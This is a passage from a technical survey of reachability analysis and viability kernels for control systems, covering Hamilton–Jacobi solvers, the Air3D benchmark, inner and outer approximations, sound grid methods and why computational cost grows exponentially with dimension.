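In the first row, the cart is approaching the wall and its value falls. In the second row, the cart is moving away, so its margin will grow, but the margin is smallest now and clipping restores the value to 0.2. In the third row, the cart is at rest in the middle and can keep its full margin, but dissipation in the step averages away the peak and makes the computed value too low.

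Practical solvers reduce this loss by estimating slopes more accurately. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) uses a fifth-order WENO scheme for the slopes and a third-order Runge–Kutta method for the time steps. WENO draws on three neighbours on each side, blending several slope estimates where V is smooth and favouring the least oscillatory ones near kinks. When the left and right slopes nearly agree, the dissipation nearly vanishes. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) still uses both methods, on a graphics processor. It clips V by its previous value instead of by l, which serves the same purpose because V starts at l and can only fall as the remaining time grows.

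### Reading off the control and lengthening the horizon

The value function also yields a controller. The safest control at s is the one that attains the maximum in H:

u*(s, t) = the u that maximises ∇V · f(s, u).

Near the cart's curved edge, ∂V/∂v is negative, so u* = −1, which is full braking. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) point out in *DeepReach* that the system has to switch to u* only at the boundary of the tube.

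The switch is hard to carry out perfectly. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, u* jumps from one end of its range to the other, possibly at unpredictable places. In *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability and Discriminating Kernels*, Mitchell (2015) doubts that a real controller could always keep a system inside the computed kernel for this reason. A digital controller holds its output constant between samples, so it may brake slightly late.

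Level-set programs often *reinitialise* V, replacing it with the signed distance to its current zero contour to keep the slopes near 1. In theory the contour does not move, but the values and gradients elsewhere no longer solve the original equation, which damages information that the controller needs.

As the horizon T grows, V never increases, because a longer trajectory has more moments at which the margin might be small. Under the conditions of the viability theorem, the viability kernel is the set where the limit of V is at least zero. A solver therefore continues until V stops changing. For the cart, values in K settle after one unit of time. Other systems settle later or only in the limit, and stopping early can again give a set larger than the kernel.

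### The Air3D benchmark

A solver for nonlinear games needs a nonlinear game with a known answer, and there are few. The usual choice is Air3D, in which one aircraft, the pursuer, tries to get within a given distance of another, the evader. Both fly in a plane at the same constant speed and control only their rates of turn. Two positions and two headings make six coordinates, but a collision depends only on where the pursuer is relative to the evader. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin therefore fix the evader at the origin and keep three: the pursuer's relative position (x₁, x₂) and relative heading x₃. With speed 5 and turn rates a for the evader and b for the pursuer, each between −1 and 1,

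x₁' = −5 + 5 cos x₃ + a x₂,
x₂' = 5 sin x₃ − a x₁,
x₃' = b − a.

The margin is l = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5, so the failure set is a cylinder of radius 5 that covers all headings. The evader maximises and the pursuer minimises, which gives

H = −5p₁ + 5p₁ cos x₃ + 5p₂ sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

The tube bulges in front of the evader, with a sharp edge along the bulge, and stops growing after about 2.6 time units.

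For identical vehicles, game theory gives the optimal turns, from which one can compute points on the tube's true boundary. Mitchell generated 238,597 such points and evaluated the numerical V, which should be zero, at each. On grids of 50 to 159 points a side, the high-order scheme had an average error between 2.5% and 1.1% of a grid cell. The largest error was 0.88 to 1.27 cells and shrank slightly more slowly than the grid spacing. With first-order slopes, the average error was nearly a whole cell and the largest was more than two cells, mostly around the sharp edge.

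Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin applied the same model to air traffic control, running about 1,600 examples with data from the Oakland control centre. They report that the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

Later work treats Air3D as ground truth. Bansal and Tomlin test a neural network on it because the tube is nonconvex, has kinks in its surface and involves both a control and an adversary. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established library on a grid with 51 points per side, and the two tubes differed by four cells out of about 11,200. In a four-dimensional pursuit game without an analytic solution, the two solvers' results at first differed by more than 7% because they used different amounts of dissipation and different rules for extrapolating V past the edge of the grid. Matching these settings reduced the difference to 0.6% or less. Agreement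 between solvers is weaker evidence than agreement with known boundary points, because two programs with the same settings can share an error.

### Comparison with the deletion algorithm

On the 25-point grid for the cart, numerical values locate the kernel's edge more precisely than labels do. At v = 0.5, the exact values are 0.375 at x = 0.5 and −0.125 at x = 1. Linear interpolation between them gives zero at x = 0.875, which is the true edge. Labels could place the edge only somewhere between the two points, and the enlarged recursion of the previous section kept both points.

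Real solvers compute only approximate values, but interpolation still works as long as V is continuous. Some other functions that describe the same set are discontinuous, such as the longest time the cart can delay failure. At v = 0.5, this time is infinite just inside the kernel but close to 0.5 just outside it, where the cart has almost stopped when it reaches the wall. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin note that near such jumps it is difficult to locate the boundary to within even one grid cell. Greater accuracy requires a finer grid, and in three dimensions halving the spacing multiplies the running time by at least eight. They make a similar complaint about viability algorithms, which locate the boundary only to the nearest cell and give no information about states on the safe side.

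The deletion algorithm's advantages over the level-set solver are that it handles certain discontinuous dynamics directly and that, with enough enlargement, the sign of its error is known. The level-set solver is designed to compute the set as accurately as possible, but Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin state that its error "may be of either sign".

This happens because the averaging step lowers a function that curves downward and raises one that curves upward. Near the cart's curved edge, V = 1 − x − v²/2 curves downward in v, so dissipation lowers V and tends to shrink the computed kernel. In Air3D the margin function is a cone that curves upward, so dissipation at first raises V and creates false-safe states. Dissipation can also have the opposite effect in a pursuit game. In Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional example, stronger dissipation enlarged the unsafe tube by about 2%.

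### What the error rates guarantee

Barles and Souganidis showed that a monotone scheme converges to the viscosity solution if it is also stable and reproduces the equation in the limit of small steps. Their theorem gives no rate, but Crandall and Lions had already proved a bound of order √h on the largest error in V for difference schemes. Halving that bound takes a grid four times finer in each direction, as with the deletion algorithm.

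Cagnetti, Gomes and Tran (2011), in *Convergence of a semi-discretization scheme for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation*, recover the √h rate in one dimension and show that the error averaged over space is of order h. Their proof requires a Hamiltonian that is convex in p. This holds when the Hamiltonian is a maximum over controls, but generally not when it is a max-min over a control and an adversary, so the order-h result does not apply to games like Air3D.

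The theory also does not cover WENO schemes, which people prefer because monotone schemes are at most first-order accurate. WENO schemes are not monotone, so the evidence for their accuracy comes mainly from tests such as Mitchell's.

Even where a convergence rate applies, it bounds the size of the error without determining its sign. If the computed value is within C√h of the true one, a state with a computed value of zero could be safe or unsafe. Accepting only states whose computed value exceeds C√h would exclude the unsafe ones, but the rates do not supply C for a particular system, and standard solvers make no such correction. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* accordingly finds that existing Hamilton–Jacobi solvers guarantee neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

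A small error in V can also cause a large error in the computed set. In the earlier example x' = 1.01 − x, the kernel is empty, but over an infinite horizon V is only 0.01 below zero at every state between −1 and 1. An upward error of just over 0.01 would make the whole interval look safe. If C were 1, ruling out such an error would require a grid spacing below 0.0001, or about 20,000 grid points for a system with one state variable.

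## What inner and outer approximations prove

A computed set proves something only if it is known to lie inside the viability kernel or to contain it. A state in an inner approximation is also in the kernel, so some control keeps the system in K forever. A state outside an outer approximation is also outside the kernel, so every control leads to failure in finite time.

Being outside an inner approximation doesn't prove that a state is unsafe, and being inside an outer approximation doesn't prove that it is safe. The empty set is an inner approximation of every kernel, and the constraint set K is always an outer one, so a valid approximation can still be useless.

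With a time step of 1, the enlarged recursion for the braking cart gives an outer approximation that, for v ≥ 0, contains the states with x + v ≤ 1.5. A cart at x = 0.8, v = 1 is outside this set, which proves that it cannot stop in time. A cart at x = 0.7, v = 0.8 is inside the set but cannot stop in time either, because the last safe position at that velocity is 0.68.

Computing both an inner and an outer approximation makes it possible to label each state safe, unsafe or undecided. Chapel and Deffuant, in *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines*, do this for a boat that has to reach an island without leaving a stretch of river. They give no convergence rate, but the true boundary lies between the two computed ones, so the error is at most the gap between them. The boat is guaranteed to reach the island only from states in the inner set, and this guarantee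 depends on how closely the fitted boundary follows the grid points. They cannot ensure a close fit in advance.

If the error of a computed value function is known to be at most E, the states with computed values above E form an inner approximation of the safe set, and those with values of at least −E form an outer one. States in the outer set but not the inner one are undecided. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses such a bound for a solver based on random sampling, so it classifies states correctly only with a stated probability. One of the four terms in its E comes from simplifying the equation and does not shrink with more computation, so some states may always remain undecided.

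### What a controller still needs

An inner approximation proves that a safe control exists from each of its states, but a controller also has to find one. For example, the box |x| ≤ 0.8, |v| ≤ 0.5 lies entirely in the cart's kernel, because even from the worst corner, x = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the cart can stop within a distance of 0.125, at x = 0.925. But at that corner the cart is moving right, and no acceleration can change its velocity instantly, so it has to leave the box.

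A controller that stores only the box has no basis for choosing u at this point, because no control keeps the cart in the box. If it leaves u at 0, the cart passes x = 0.875 after 0.15 time units and can no longer avoid the wall.

One remedy is to replace the box with its own viability kernel. By the stopping-distance argument, this means removing the states with x > 0.8 − v²/2 for v ≥ 0, and their mirror image. This removes only 2.6% of the box's area and leaves a controlled invariant set. The controller then needs a rule for choosing a control that keeps each state in the set.

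Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, obtain this rule as a by-product. Their systems move in discrete steps and choose among a finite list of modes. As in Saint-Pierre's recursion, every state in the set, not only those on the boundary, needs a mode that leads back into the set, because a single step can carry an interior state out of it. The algorithm divides the set into boxes and records which modes work in each, so its output includes a controller.

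Alternatively, the controller can store plans. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) finds individual safe states for linear systems with convex constraints and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. If two states have safe plans, a weighted average of the states is safe under the same weighted average of the plans. The cart's box is the hull of its four corners. The state x = 0.8, v = 0 is halfway between two corners whose plans brake in opposite directions and then rest. The average of these plans is u = 0, which keeps the cart in place. Following the plan is safe even when the state leaves the hull.

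An outer approximation that is contained in K and larger than the kernel cannot be controlled invariant, because the kernel is the largest controlled invariant subset of K.

### Exact answers over a finite horizon

A system that can avoid failure forever can also avoid it until time T. The finite-horizon safe set therefore contains the viability kernel, so even an exact computation of that set gives only an outer approximation of the kernel.

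From x = 0.8 and v = 1, the cart hits the wall after about 0.225 time units under full braking, and no other control delays the impact longer. Because the impact comes after the horizon T = 0.2, the state still belongs to the exact safe set for that horizon. At v = 1 that set extends to x = 0.82, whereas the kernel ends at x = 0.5. The computation therefore detects only about half of the unsafe area in K.

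The usual vocabulary hides this difference. *Contract2Reach* (2026), for example, calls the complement of the finite-horizon tube simply the safe set.

An inner approximation of a finite-horizon safe set can also contain false-safe states. The algorithm of Kaynama and colleagues tests each state only up to a chosen horizon, so its hull is an inner approximation for that horizon. With a horizon of 0.2 and a short sampling interval, the cart at x = 0.8, v = 0.9 would pass the test, although it needs 0.405 units of rail to stop and only 0.2 remains. A plan proves safety for all time if it also ends in a set already known to be controlled invariant. For the cart, the plan can end at rest anywhere on the rail.

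*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, by Liniger and Lygeros, addresses the same problem in path planning for miniature race cars. The planner repeatedly chooses the path that makes the most progress over a short horizon. If it checks only that this path stays on the track, it often picks one that ends in a state with no feasible continuation. Allowing only paths that stay in the viability kernel prevents this, as long as the model matches the car.

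### A kernel that vanishes under the smallest change

Let K be the interval from 0 to 1. If x' = 0, nothing moves, so the viability kernel is all of K. If x' = η for any η above 0, every trajectory starting in K reaches x = 1 within 1/η time units and then leaves K, so the kernel is empty.

Now suppose that a program computes velocities only to within ε, because it rounds numbers or treats a whole cell of states at once. A sound inner approximation must be correct for every system that fits this information. If the true system is x' = 0, its kernel is K. But x' = ε also fits, and its kernel is empty, so the program must return the empty set. This is true however small ε is, so no inner approximation computed this way converges to K.

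Outer approximations do not have this difficulty. For x' = η, an outer approximation becomes empty once ε is less than η. In general, small changes in the dynamics can make a kernel collapse but cannot make it suddenly grow, so Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre can prove convergence from outside without assuming robustness.

The cart is robust enough for convergence from inside. If an adversary can change both x' and v' by up to ε, the cart must reach velocity −ε to be sure it is no longer moving right, and its brakes have an effective strength of only 1 − ε. Stopping then takes a distance of up to (v + ε)²/(2(1 − ε)). At v = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last safe position is 0.485 instead of 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 as ε goes to zero. A method that treats its own errors as an adversary converges from inside when these robust kernels approach the true kernel as ε goes to zero.

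Li and Liu prove a result with the same asymmetry using interval arithmetic, which returns guaranteed bounds instead of rounded numbers. Their outer approximations can come arbitrarily close to the largest controlled invariant set without further conditions, but inner approximations that are themselves controlled invariant require a robustness condition, roughly that some control can keep the state in the set with some margin.

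A weaker condition is enough for a fixed number of steps. Chapel and Deffuant require that every state in the interior of the set that can reach the target in n + 1 steps has a control leading to the interior of the set for n steps. The analogous condition holds for x' = 0, since a point in the interior of the interval stays there. But if an algorithm keeps a grid point only when its successor lies at least h inside the current set, each pass trims about h from each end of the interval, and nothing remains after roughly 1/(2h) passes. A finer grid makes the result accurate for any fixed number of passes, but the final set is empty on every grid.

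### Distance and volume

Convergence theorems also use different measures of closeness. The *Hausdorff distance* between two sets is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. The volume error is the volume of the region that belongs to only one of them. In general, a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other.

A fine grid of points in a square is close to the square in Hausdorff distance but has no volume. Adding a single false-safe state far from the kernel makes the Hausdorff distance large but leaves the volume error unchanged. For the system x' = x on the interval from −1 to 1, the kernel is the single point 0, so the empty set is an inner approximation with zero volume error even though it misses the only safe state.

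For closed outer approximations of a bounded kernel, convergence in distance implies convergence in volume. Inner approximations need separate arguments, because finite grids of points inside the kernel can converge to it in distance while having zero volume.

The distinction matters for safety because errors that occupy a small volume can still lie in states the system often visits. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) obtains an inner approximation that holds except on a set of measure less than 10⁻³ in a domain of measure 1,000, and calls the effect of this set negligible for all practical purposes. But the bound limits the size of this set, not its location. A driver who leaves the control unchanged until the cart reaches the edge of the kernel visits the states where classification errors usually lie.

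### A sound method on a grid

In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai replace grid points with cells and track everything that could happen to any state in a cell. The system moves in discrete steps, each of which multiplies the distance between two states by at most a known Lipschitz constant Λ.

Under a control u, the centre c of a cell with half-width η moves to f(c, u), and every other state in the cell lands within Λη of that point. The program therefore records every cell that touches the box of half-width Λη around f(c, u) as a possible successor. One extra cell stands for everything outside the grid.

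The margin l needs the same treatment. If its Lipschitz constant is λ, it lies between l(c) − λη and l(c) + λη throughout the cell. The program then computes two values for each cell s by repeating

- lower(s) = min{ l(c) − λη, max over u of min over successors s' of lower(s') },
- upper(s) = min{ l(c) + λη, max over u of max over successors s' of upper(s') }.

For the lower value, an adversary chooses among a cell's possible successors, while for the upper value, the controller chooses the successor as well as the control u. The true value of every state in the cell lies between the two final values.

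If the final lower value is positive, the whole cell is safe, and the control that attains the maximum keeps the margin at least that large at every step. The program can store this control for each cell, so the inner approximation also provides a controller. If the upper value is zero or negative after k passes, every control sequence leads to failure within k steps. This result holds even if the program stops early, whereas the lower values are valid only once they have stopped changing, because until then they cover a finite horizon.

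For the cart with time step ρ, the Lipschitz constant is 1 + ρ, so the centre of the next cell can lie up to (2 + ρ)η from where the control sends the current centre. This caution therefore amounts to an extra speed of (2 + ρ)η/ρ, which is about 0.08 with ρ = 0.3 and 10,000 cells. The lower value gives this extra speed to the adversary, while Saint-Pierre's enlargement gives the same extra speed, apart from the allowance for Euler's method, to the controller.

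A cell remains undecided if its lower value is at most zero and its upper value is positive. The program halves each undecided cell along its longest side, recomputes both values and repeats until the cells reach a minimum size. It can then count the remaining undecided cells as unsafe, which keeps the safe set an inner approximation.

For x' = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, this splitting leaves every cell undecided at every resolution. The box around each cell touches a neighbour, so the adversary can move the state from cell to cell until it leaves K, while the controller in the upper value can keep it in place. Li and Liu warn that such spurious transitions in finite models of this kind can leave the computed safe set empty.

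Tabbara and colleagues test the method on five systems. In each, the controller must also reach a target, which adds a term to the formulas above. The percentages give the share of the state space, by volume, that the program could label as either inside or outside.

| System | State variables | Labelled | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, without control | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
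| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Dubins car, without splitting | 3 | 83.5% | 3 s |
| Planar double integrator | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Kinematic bicycle | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

The Dubins car drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its percentage follows from the reported cell counts. The planar double integrator is two braking carts moving at right angles, with a wider range of positions. The bicycle is a simple model of a car with variable speed and steering angle. Its percentage is low because the next round of splitting exceeded the laptop's 18 GB of memory.

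They also ran the Dubins car without a target, so it only had to stay safe. The program labelled 973,616 of the 1,728,000 equal cells safe and 464,032 unsafe, and left 17% undecided. They simulated one random start from each safe cell for 1,000 steps, and the margin never fell below the computed bound. They tried every possible control sequence from nine starts in each unsafe cell, and all of them failed within the predicted number of steps. Simulations cannot prove soundness, but these would probably have exposed a serious programming error.

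The method has a convergence theorem for problems with a target, where a discount factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of later steps. The theorem requires γΛ < 1 and a system that never leaves the grid. It does not cover the problem of staying safe forever, which needs γ = 1 because a discount makes the value of every safe state exactly zero. The example x' = 0 shows that no such theorem can hold for that problem without a robustness condition.

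### Do viability algorithms call unsafe states safe?

Tabbara and colleagues claim that existing viability algorithms give guarantees only in the limit of fine grids and may otherwise include unsafe states.

The system x' = 0.01 on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how rounding can produce false-safe states. With a time step of 0.1, each step moves the state by 0.001. If grid points are 0.01 apart, a program that rounds to the nearest one puts the state back where it started. Every point is then its own successor, so the recursion keeps all 101 points even though the true kernel is empty. With cells of width 0.01, the sound method leaves the interval undecided, but it can prove that every state is unsafe once the cells are narrower than 0.001.

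However, the claim is too broad as a description of Saint-Pierre's algorithm. If the enlargement is large enough, the true kernel lies within a known distance of the computed grid points, so adding balls of that radius around the points gives an outer approximation at every resolution. The claim holds when the enlargement is too small, or when someone treats the grid points alone as the kernel. Neither version of the standard algorithm can prove that a state is safe.

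Liniger and Lygeros change the algorithm to provide that missing proof. They treat the displacement between a state and its grid point as an opponent's move and compute a discriminating kernel. Every state in the cell around a surviving grid point then has a control that keeps the system in the kernel. In their simulations and experiments, the cars drove more safely with the discriminating kernel than with the standard one, but had slightly longer lap times.

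### What every guarantee assumes

A proof about f applies to a real system only as far as f describes that system. If the cart's brakes are 10% weaker than in the model, its last safe position at v = 1 is 0.444 instead of 0.5, so even an exact kernel for the model includes false-safe states between these positions. The race-car planner uses four state variables instead of the full model's six and assumes that the car can change velocity instantly from one segment of the path to the next. Restricting these changes makes the paths easier to follow but does not remove the mismatch between the planner's model and the full model.

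The computation of f also has to be accurate. Tabbara and colleagues compute each step by numerical integration and note that validated solvers could bound the error. They also allow only a few controls, such as full left, straight and full right. A state that is safe with these controls is still safe when the full range is available, but a state labelled unsafe might be safe with a control that is not on the list. They give a way to cover a continuous range of controls, but it makes the successor boxes larger.

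A robust kernel guarantees safety only if the disturbance stays within the bound used to compute it. If the wind can reach 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.2, the cart's last safe position at v = 1 moves from 0.375 to 0.286. A cart that starts between these positions can then hit the wall even though the kernel was computed correctly.

A guarantee for discrete steps does not cover the time between samples, as in the braking cart example on the 25-point grid. The Dubins car above travels 0.3 units between samples, so it can cut about 0.02 units into the round obstacle while both samples lie outside it. Tabbara and colleagues leave the extension to continuous time for later work.

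A continuous-time kernel does not solve this problem, because it is computed as if the controller could react at any instant. A cart moving at a constant v = 1, with samples 0.1 time units apart, may be at x = 0.49 at one sample, inside the kernel, and at x = 0.59 at the next, when it is too late to brake. Kaynama and colleagues mention clinical trials of automatic blood glucose control in which the controller could give insulin only every 30 minutes.

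Their algorithm accounts for the gaps between samples by requiring every sampled state to stay at least Mδ from the failure set, where M is the maximum speed and δ is the time between samples. This ensures that the system cannot reach the failure set before the next sample. For the cart with δ = 0.1, the requirement shrinks K to |x| ≤ 0.9, |v| ≤ 0.9, which removes 19% of its area before the search for safe states begins.

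## Why the cost grows exponentially with dimension

The bicycle model in the previous section used up a laptop's memory with only five state variables. A grid with N points along each axis has N^d points in d dimensions, so each additional state variable multiplies the storage by N. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

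The table assumes 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per stored value. The last column shows how much more work a solver does when the grid spacing is halved.

| State variables | Stored values | Memory | Work at half the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 KB | × 8 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB | × 16 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB | × 32 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 GB | × 64 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB | × 128 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ bytes | × 2,048 |

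A braking cart that can move in three-dimensional space has three positions and three velocities, so its table takes 4 TB. A drone also has three angles and three rates of rotation, so its table would have twelve variables and take 4 × 10²⁴ bytes. At this resolution, a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only one more variable.

A solver usually needs more than one such table. ToolboxLS, Mitchell's MATLAB library for level-set methods, keeps a full-size array for each intermediate quantity, such as the slope in each direction. In five dimensions, the slopes alone add five arrays of 40 GB each. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) avoids these arrays by finishing the calculation at one grid point before moving to the next.

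### Time steps and controls

The solver has to update every grid point in every time step, and the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition limits the step length according to the grid spacing h. If each of the d state variables can change at a speed of up to 1, a step can be at most h/d long. With 100 points between −1 and 1 in each dimension, h is about 0.02, so one unit of time takes about 50d steps. This requires 150 million point updates in three dimensions and 3 × 10¹⁴ in six. At a billion updates per second, the six-dimensional problem takes three and a half days, and a ten-dimensional one takes 1.6 million years.

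Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 2^d and doubles the number of steps, so the computation grows by the factor of 2^(d+1) shown in the table. Measured running times roughly agree. When Weekly and Bayen refined the Air3D grid from 51 to 101 points per axis, the running time rose by a factor of 11, compared with a predicted 15. In a four-dimensional game, going from 31 to 51 points per axis increased the running time by a factor of 13.5, compared with a predicted 12.

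Where only the √h error bound applies, halving the bound requires cutting the grid spacing h to a quarter, which multiplies the work by 256 in three dimensions and 4,096 in five.

The amount of computation can also grow exponentially with the number of controls. With eleven settings for each of four controls, a brute-force search tries 14,641 combinations at every grid point. Hamilton–Jacobi solvers can often skip this search. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, a formula gives the maximum in the Hamiltonian, as the term |∂V/∂v| does for the cart. Bansal and Tomlin point out that most mechanical systems have this form.

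### How far grid solvers reach

In 2008, *Randomized Algorithm*, by Djeridane, Cruck and Lygeros, called viability computations above four dimensions "no practical option", though it mentioned efforts to reach six for problems in aeronautics. By 2020, Bansal and Tomlin put the limit for direct use at five dimensions. They noted that researchers had tried seven on very coarse grids, but the value function quickly accumulated numerical errors.

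*OptimizedDP* handles six dimensions, which Bui and colleagues consider the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. If the program stores only the old and new values at each grid point, 32 GB is enough for about 40 points per axis in six dimensions, 24 in seven and 9 in ten. A grid with 9 points per axis is only twice as fine as the 25-point grid used earlier for the cart, which had 5 per axis.

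Recent progress has mostly been in speed. *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a solver built on a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for one task. The solver recomputed the safe set of a four-variable car model five times per second as obstacles changed, up to 142 times faster than ToolboxLS on a 16-thread processor. At 100 grid points per axis, each extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid by 100, so a speedup of that size offsets about one extra variable.

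Weekly and Bayen's 2026 solver does the same kind of work on a workstation graphics card. The table gives its time for one complete solution on that card and on a small computer meant for robots. The last column gives the time for hj_reachability, an established library, on the same workstation card.

| Problem | Grid points | Workstation card | Robot computer | hj_reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
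| Air3D, 51 per axis | 133,000 | 8.9 ms | 29 ms | 52 ms |
| Air3D, 101 per axis | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms | 804 ms |
| 4D pursuit game, 31 per axis | 924,000 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 150 ms |
| 4D pursuit game, 51 per axis | 6.8 million | 222 ms | – | 3,885 ms |

A robot that updates its safe set 30 times per second has 33 ms for each solution. The workstation card can solve the four-dimensional game in that time with 31 points per axis, but not with 51. These times depend on using 4-byte arithmetic, which was 21 to 33 times faster on this card than 8-byte arithmetic but changed the label of up to 0.1% of cells in four dimensions.

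If the time per grid point stayed the same, a grid with 51 points per axis would take 11 seconds in five dimensions and nearly ten minutes in six. The six-dimensional table would also need 70 GB, and the card has only 20 GB. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", so the growth remains exponential.

### Would random points help?

Djeridane, Cruck and Lygeros hoped to avoid the curse of dimensionality by running the deletion algorithm on random points, whose number the user can fix in advance, whatever the dimension.

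The points still have to cover the state space. Saint-Pierre's enlargement depends on h, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest point. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, a ball of radius h is a cube of volume (2h)^d. The balls around the points have to cover the cube from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, which has volume 2^d, so at least (1/h)^d points are needed, wherever they lie. For h = 0.01 and six state variables, that is 10¹² points.

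In one test, Djeridane and colleagues use the braking cart with N = 22,000 points and set h to 1/√N, about 0.007, which a regular grid of that size would achieve. They keep the same formula for a system with three state variables and 65,000 points, where it gives h = 0.004. But no arrangement of 65,000 points in the three-dimensional cube can bring h below about 0.025, so the enlargement is too small to guarantee an outer approximation. They acknowledge that random sampling loses this guarantee and that any run may produce a bad result.

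For an error of 5%, they report 22,000, 65,000, 120,000 and 350,000 points in two to five dimensions, and they describe this growth as polynomial. Four counts are too few to establish that, and these also fit exponential growth by a factor of about 2.5 per dimension.

### A lower bound for dynamic programming

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth for one broad class of control problems.

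In these problems, the state is a point in an n-dimensional unit cube and the control is a point in an m-dimensional one. At each step, the controller incurs a cost g(x, u) and the system moves to a random next state y with probability density P(y | x, u). A discount factor α < 1 applies to later costs. Both g and P are Lipschitz, and g is bounded. The algorithm must compute the lowest expected total cost from every state to within ε. It can query g and P at any points, choosing each point based on earlier answers.

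In the worst case, the number of queries is at least of order

(1 / ((1 − α)²ε))^(2n+m).

Under a *mixing condition*, (1 − α)² becomes 1 − α. The condition holds if there is a set of states that the system can reach in one step from any state, under any control, with at least a fixed probability density. The exponent is 2n + m because P depends on the present state, the next state and the control. With six state variables and two controls, the exponent is 14, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by about 16,000.

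The proof changes the problem only at points the algorithm has not evaluated, so the algorithm cannot detect the change. *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) gives a version with one state variable and no control. The cost equals the state, and the transition density P is 1 everywhere, so the next state is uniformly random. The proof divides the square of all pairs (x, y) of current and next states into cells of side δ.

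If the algorithm makes too few queries, many columns of this square contain many unqueried cells. The proof constructs a second problem by changing P in each of these columns. It raises P by a small pyramid on the unqueried cells with low y and lowers it by the same pyramid on equally many with high y. The total probability stays 1 and P stays Lipschitz, but the system moves to low-cost states slightly more often. This lowers the expected cost by an amount of order δ at each step and δ/(1 − α) in total. Every queried value is unchanged, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both problems. That answer can be right for both only if δ/(1 − α) is at most of order ε, which requires at least the order of (1/((1 − α)ε))² queries.

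Choosing the queries adaptively does not help, because every answer is 1. The same paper describes a grid method that starts on a coarse grid and moves to finer ones after a few iterations on each. Under the mixing condition, the computation it requires matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The exponential growth in this class of problems therefore does not result from using grids.

The 1989 bound also holds when only the average error over all states has to be small. Chow and Tsitsiklis had claimed the same bound for finding a near-optimal controller. In an erratum to *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) say that their short argument does not prove this claim, though they still think it is probably true.

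The theorem does not apply to viability kernels because it assumes random jumps with a smooth density and a discounted sum of costs, neither of which the cart has. But a simpler construction shows that the same difficulty arises in viability problems.

For a system that never moves, x' = 0, in a d-dimensional unit cube, the value function is the margin function l. Suppose every query of l returns ε, as it would if the whole cube were safe. The cube contains (1/(4ε))^d cells with sides of length 4ε, so an algorithm that makes fewer queries than this misses at least one cell. At the centre of that cell, l could fall to −ε without a slope steeper than 1. The algorithm gives the same answer whether or not this hole exists, so it either includes unsafe states when the hole exists or leaves out safe states when it doesn't. For ε = 0.01, ruling out every such hole takes 244 million queries in six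 dimensions and about 10¹⁴ in ten. If the hole is in a randomly chosen cell, the probability that random queries find it is at most the fraction of cells queried.

In practice, l is often a known formula, but the dynamics can also create a hole that the queries miss. Suppose x stays fixed while an extra variable z, which must stay between −1 and 1, changes at the rate b(x). If b is zero everywhere, every state is safe, but if b is positive inside a single unqueried cell, every state with x in that cell eventually leaves K.

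### Counting the possible answers

Even an algorithm with unlimited access to l and f must output its answer, which can take a number of bits exponential in d. If we divide the unit cube into N = (1/(3ε))^d cells of side 3ε and place in each cell a pyramid of slope 1 that points either up or down, we can form 2^N different functions. Any two of them are 3ε apart at the centre of some cell, so no single description can be within ε of both. Telling all the functions apart therefore takes at least N bits.

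About this many bits are also enough. On a grid with spacing ε, neighbouring values of a Lipschitz function differ by at most a multiple of ε, so a few bits per point can record the change from one point to the next. Describing an arbitrary Lipschitz function to accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−d) bits.

For ε = 0.01, the lower count is about 170 MB in six dimensions and 210 TB in ten. It applies to every way of storing the function, so a neural network with 32-bit weights would need more than 50 trillion weights to represent every ten-dimensional case.

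When x' = 0, the state never moves, so the value function equals the margin function. Any Lipschitz function can therefore be a value function, and the count applies directly to the class of all Lipschitz reachability problems. Storing only the boundary of the safe set lowers the exponent just from d to d − 1, if the boundary is the graph of a Lipschitz function, as the cart's curve x = 1 − v²/2 is.

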